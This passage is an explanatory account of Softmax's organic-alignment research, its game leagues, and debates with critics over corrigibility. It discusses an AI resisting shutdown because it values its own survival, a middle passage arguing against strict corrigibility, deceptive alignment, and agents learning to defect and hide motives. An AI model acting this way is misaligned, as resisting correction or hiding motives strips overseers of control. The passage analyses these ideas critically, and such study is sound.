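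A supporter defended this order of work in *Alignment first, intelligence later*, a forum post from around the time of the launch. The supporter argued that most leading laboratories build an intelligent system from simple components and then try to steer it, which risks creating powerful agents with goals nobody understands. Softmax would instead start with the alignment it wants and develop intelligence to serve that alignment. The supporter did not speak for the company, but disclosed having friends there and having received research funding from it.

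In one of the few descriptions of early results, the post says that small virtual agents tend to discover stable roles that support the group, but it gives no measurements. Even a well-documented finding of this kind would leave open the main question of whether the agents care about each other, since a miller and a baker can have stable roles that support each other while caring only about being paid.

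### From tiny agents to game leagues

Softmax's first benchmark was the Alignment League Benchmark, which the company's *CoGames* describes as a suite of games meant to measure how well AI agents align, coordinate and collaborate with other agents and with humans. The suite, housed in the cogames package, had only one game, the territorial contest Cogs vs Clips. Users could train agents and submit them to a public leaderboard.

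PyPI's *cogames* (2026), the benchmark's page on the public index of Python software, shows that by May 30, 2026, Softmax had emptied the package and left a notice directing users to a replacement, Coworld. The old commands for playing and training had depended on infrastructure that no longer existed.

A Coworld combines a game, its players and the records needed to understand each match. Softmax's *Coworld* describes how a user runs a match, inspects what happened, improves the player and runs another match. The package includes a tool for estimating how many matches are needed to compare an old player fairly with a new one, and people can join some matches alongside AI agents. Softmax was still developing the package in November 2026. In the package description, Softmax promises "smarter agents" but does not mention alignment.

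By late 2026, Softmax was inviting visitors to its home page, *Train, eval, test, repeat*, to pair with a coding agent and climb the rankings of its game leagues. This is a considerable change from June 2025, when Shear described the team's work training very small programs from scratch. Users can still train their own model, but they can also take a large commercial one and improve its prompts, memory or the software around it.

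Softmax connects the leagues to its mission by arguing that today's AI systems train on static, single-player problems, whereas alignment in the real world means dealing with a changing social environment. It says skills such as cooperation and negotiation carry over from the games to the real world, but offers no evidence for this on the page. A league also rewards winning, so players will learn to cooperate only where cooperation wins games. In the Neural MMO competition, for example, both winning teams switched off giving.

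Softmax's mission has changed less than its products. The company still says that all its work pursues organic alignment, though it now studies how agents learn "when and how to share goals". Adding "when" is sensible, because an agent that shared goals with everybody would be easy to exploit.

In October 2026 Bloomin and Shear published two essays, which Softmax's *Essays and research* summarizes in a sentence or two each. "Origins of Trust" starts from the idea that every alignment plan ends with AI systems that people trust, and contrasts two theories of where that trust comes from. These are probably control and organic alignment under new names. "The Field of AI Alignment" surveys the main approaches, including the assumptions, funders and weakest points of each. The emphasis on trust and the systematic comparison with rival approaches are new, but neither summary suggests that the company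 has given up its original goal.

### Following a specification

In a 2025 forum discussion of Softmax's mission, a commenter wanted AI systems that follow a specification precisely and are corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or shut them down. The commenter could not see how training in simulated worlds would produce such systems.

Shear agreed that it could not do so, and said this was intentional. He argued that any fixed specification of goodness is a model, and that every model breaks when conditions differ enough from those it was made for. A superintelligent AI would create such conditions, so holding it to a specification would guarantee bad behavior. Making it obey people instead would only postpone the disaster, because someone would eventually give a bad order or want something bad, and the AI would carry it out. He thought the only stable solution was an AI that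 chooses to care about people and sees itself as part of human civilization.

Shear's answer to the commenter is clear and consistent, since he was rejecting the goal and not claiming to reach it another way. But his argument also counts against organic alignment, because an AI's own idea of flourishing is also a model, which it would have learned in simple worlds and would have to apply in very different ones. Shear could reply that an organically aligned AI keeps learning, but people can also keep revising a specification, provided the AI lets them. The commenter thought an AI could come to endorse its values on reflection and still be corrigible and follow a specification, and Shear gave no reason why it couldn't.

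Shear also wanted an agent that cares about the survival of the larger whole and of its parts, "including itself". Such an agent would have some reason to resist being shut down. If its idea of flourishing turned out to be wrong, people might then be unable to correct it.

A later company essay, *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), takes a more moderate position than Shear's, and one that is easier to defend. It argues that an AI loyal to people's preferences as of 2026 would not be truly aligned, because people and societies keep changing their minds. But Agarwal counts obeying users, following a written constitution and accepting shutdown as important forms of corrigibility, and also wants AI systems to stay open to correction by a network of people, institutions and other agents. Agarwal recognizes that members of this network will disagree, which leaves the problem of whose correction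 should prevail.

### Cancer and coups

The forum critic who had raised scalable oversight also questioned Shear on Twitter. Shear had said that organically aligned agents sit in a "shared attractor basin". In dynamical systems, this means a set of states from which a system drifts towards the same resting point, like a marble in a bowl. Inside the basin, he said, getting smarter helps an agent stay aligned, but every agent has to keep aligning itself constantly, and any step can go wrong. For this reason, he compared failures of organic alignment to cancer and failures of hierarchical alignment to coups.

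The critic asked whether this stability depended on attack not being much easier than defense, because if it were, a few hostile agents might destroy a group whose other members were all well aligned. Shear replied that a body needs cells that generally try to stay aligned and are good at it, and an immune system for when that fails. He added that endless growth is a form of cancer, so an AI trying to become a singleton (a single agent that dominates all others) has already turned cancerous.

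Shear accepted the critic's point and explained why a group needs a defense, but he gave no reason to expect the defense to win. Immune systems often lose to cancer, and life goes on because other organisms survive. Humanity would have no such backup if one misaligned AI could do enough damage. The critic made the same point, arguing that if attackers had a strong advantage, the defense would be "paper thin" and give people a false sense of security.

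The immune system also weakens the contrast between organic and hierarchical alignment. It destroys cells that misbehave, which is a kind of control, and Softmax holds that systems of control are always hierarchies. If organic alignment needs enforcement too, somebody has to decide which agents count as cancerous. That could be difficult because Softmax wants groups to keep combining into larger agents, and healthy and cancerous growth may look alike for some time.

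Shear's comparison does suggest one advantage, which the critic also noticed. Organic alignment might reduce the risk of rare, very large failures but cause more small ones. People could learn from the small failures and repair the damage, as long as none of them spread.

### What evolution can show

Softmax says it chose the word "organic" because this is the form of alignment that evolution has found most often for living things. The critic considered this weak evidence. Evolution can only make small changes to what already exists, so its failure to use top-down design doesn't show that such design works badly. The objection is a good one, since wheels work very well even though evolution never produced a wheeled animal. Shear's quoted replies do not address it.

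The biological examples show that large numbers of simple agents can cooperate reliably without a central planner. They are weaker evidence that AI systems and people could do the same. Nearly all the cells in a body descend from one fertilized egg and carry the same genes, and most cannot survive outside it. AI systems and humans have no such common descent, and an AI may be able to copy itself and leave.

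Softmax gives a partial answer in its reading list, suggesting that agents need a basic interdependence through trade before they can form a whole. It calls this interdependence "the seed of care", which can grow into full alignment. The forum critic's main doubt was about this growth, since agents might adopt cooperative values deeply or might cooperate only while it benefits them. The critic saw no reason to expect Softmax's method to produce deeper values than conventional training.

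An observation Agarwal reports about an online poll makes the doubt more pressing. In the poll, everyone presses a red or a blue button. People who press red survive regardless, while people who press blue survive only if more than half of all players also press blue. The most people die when blue falls just short of a majority. Everyone survives if all players press red or if a majority press blue, and the majority is much easier to achieve.

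Language models that answered quickly often chose blue. When asked to reason explicitly, they more often chose red, because red is never worse for the person pressing it. Agarwal warns that small changes in wording can alter the answers, so the pattern is only suggestive. Still, it runs against the mission statement's claim that smarter agents become more capable of aligning themselves.

Agarwal blames the way developers train models to reason on mathematics and coding problems, where ignoring the social setting is usually right. As a remedy, Agarwal proposes "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution", in which agents would earn rewards for reasoning well about other agents and for continuing to cooperate when tempted not to. This would be a more specific program than the one in the mission statement, but Agarwal presents no trained agents or results.

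### Tyrants and parasites

Another forum commenter pointed out that human groups, which Softmax offers as examples of organic alignment, also produced Stalin and Mao. People usually explain such cases by saying that power corrupts, but the commenter suggested that they could also be explained by deceptive alignment, in which someone appears to share the group's goals until they are strong enough to pursue their own. The commenter added that AI systems aligned with one another might come to regard humans as parasites on the larger whole. The commenter, who was addressing Shear, had found nothing by Softmax that mentioned either risk.

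Agarwal's essay, published about a year later, comes closest to an answer. Agarwal concedes that cooperation in nature and society has a terrible record, including cancers, mass slavery and factory farming. A world of many AI agents might make things worse, because agents in an arms race could more quickly learn to defect and hide their motives. Agarwal argues for going ahead because such a world may be coming anyway, and because many limited agents, checked by reputation, audits and institutions, may be safer than one extremely powerful AI that developers have a single chance to get right.

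This is a fair reply to the example of Stalin and Mao, since both gained power by escaping such checks. It also brings back much of the external control that the mission statement criticizes, and the checks would have to work on agents that may hide their motives better than people do.

The worry about parasites is harder to answer. Agarwal acknowledges it indirectly, writing that humans may someday be the "vulnerable cooperators" who depend on others to press blue. By Softmax's definition, organic alignment arises in groups whose members depend on one another. As AI grows more capable, people will depend on it more, but it may depend on them less. Organic alignment could then work best while AI is weak and fail once it is strong, which is the fault Softmax finds in control.
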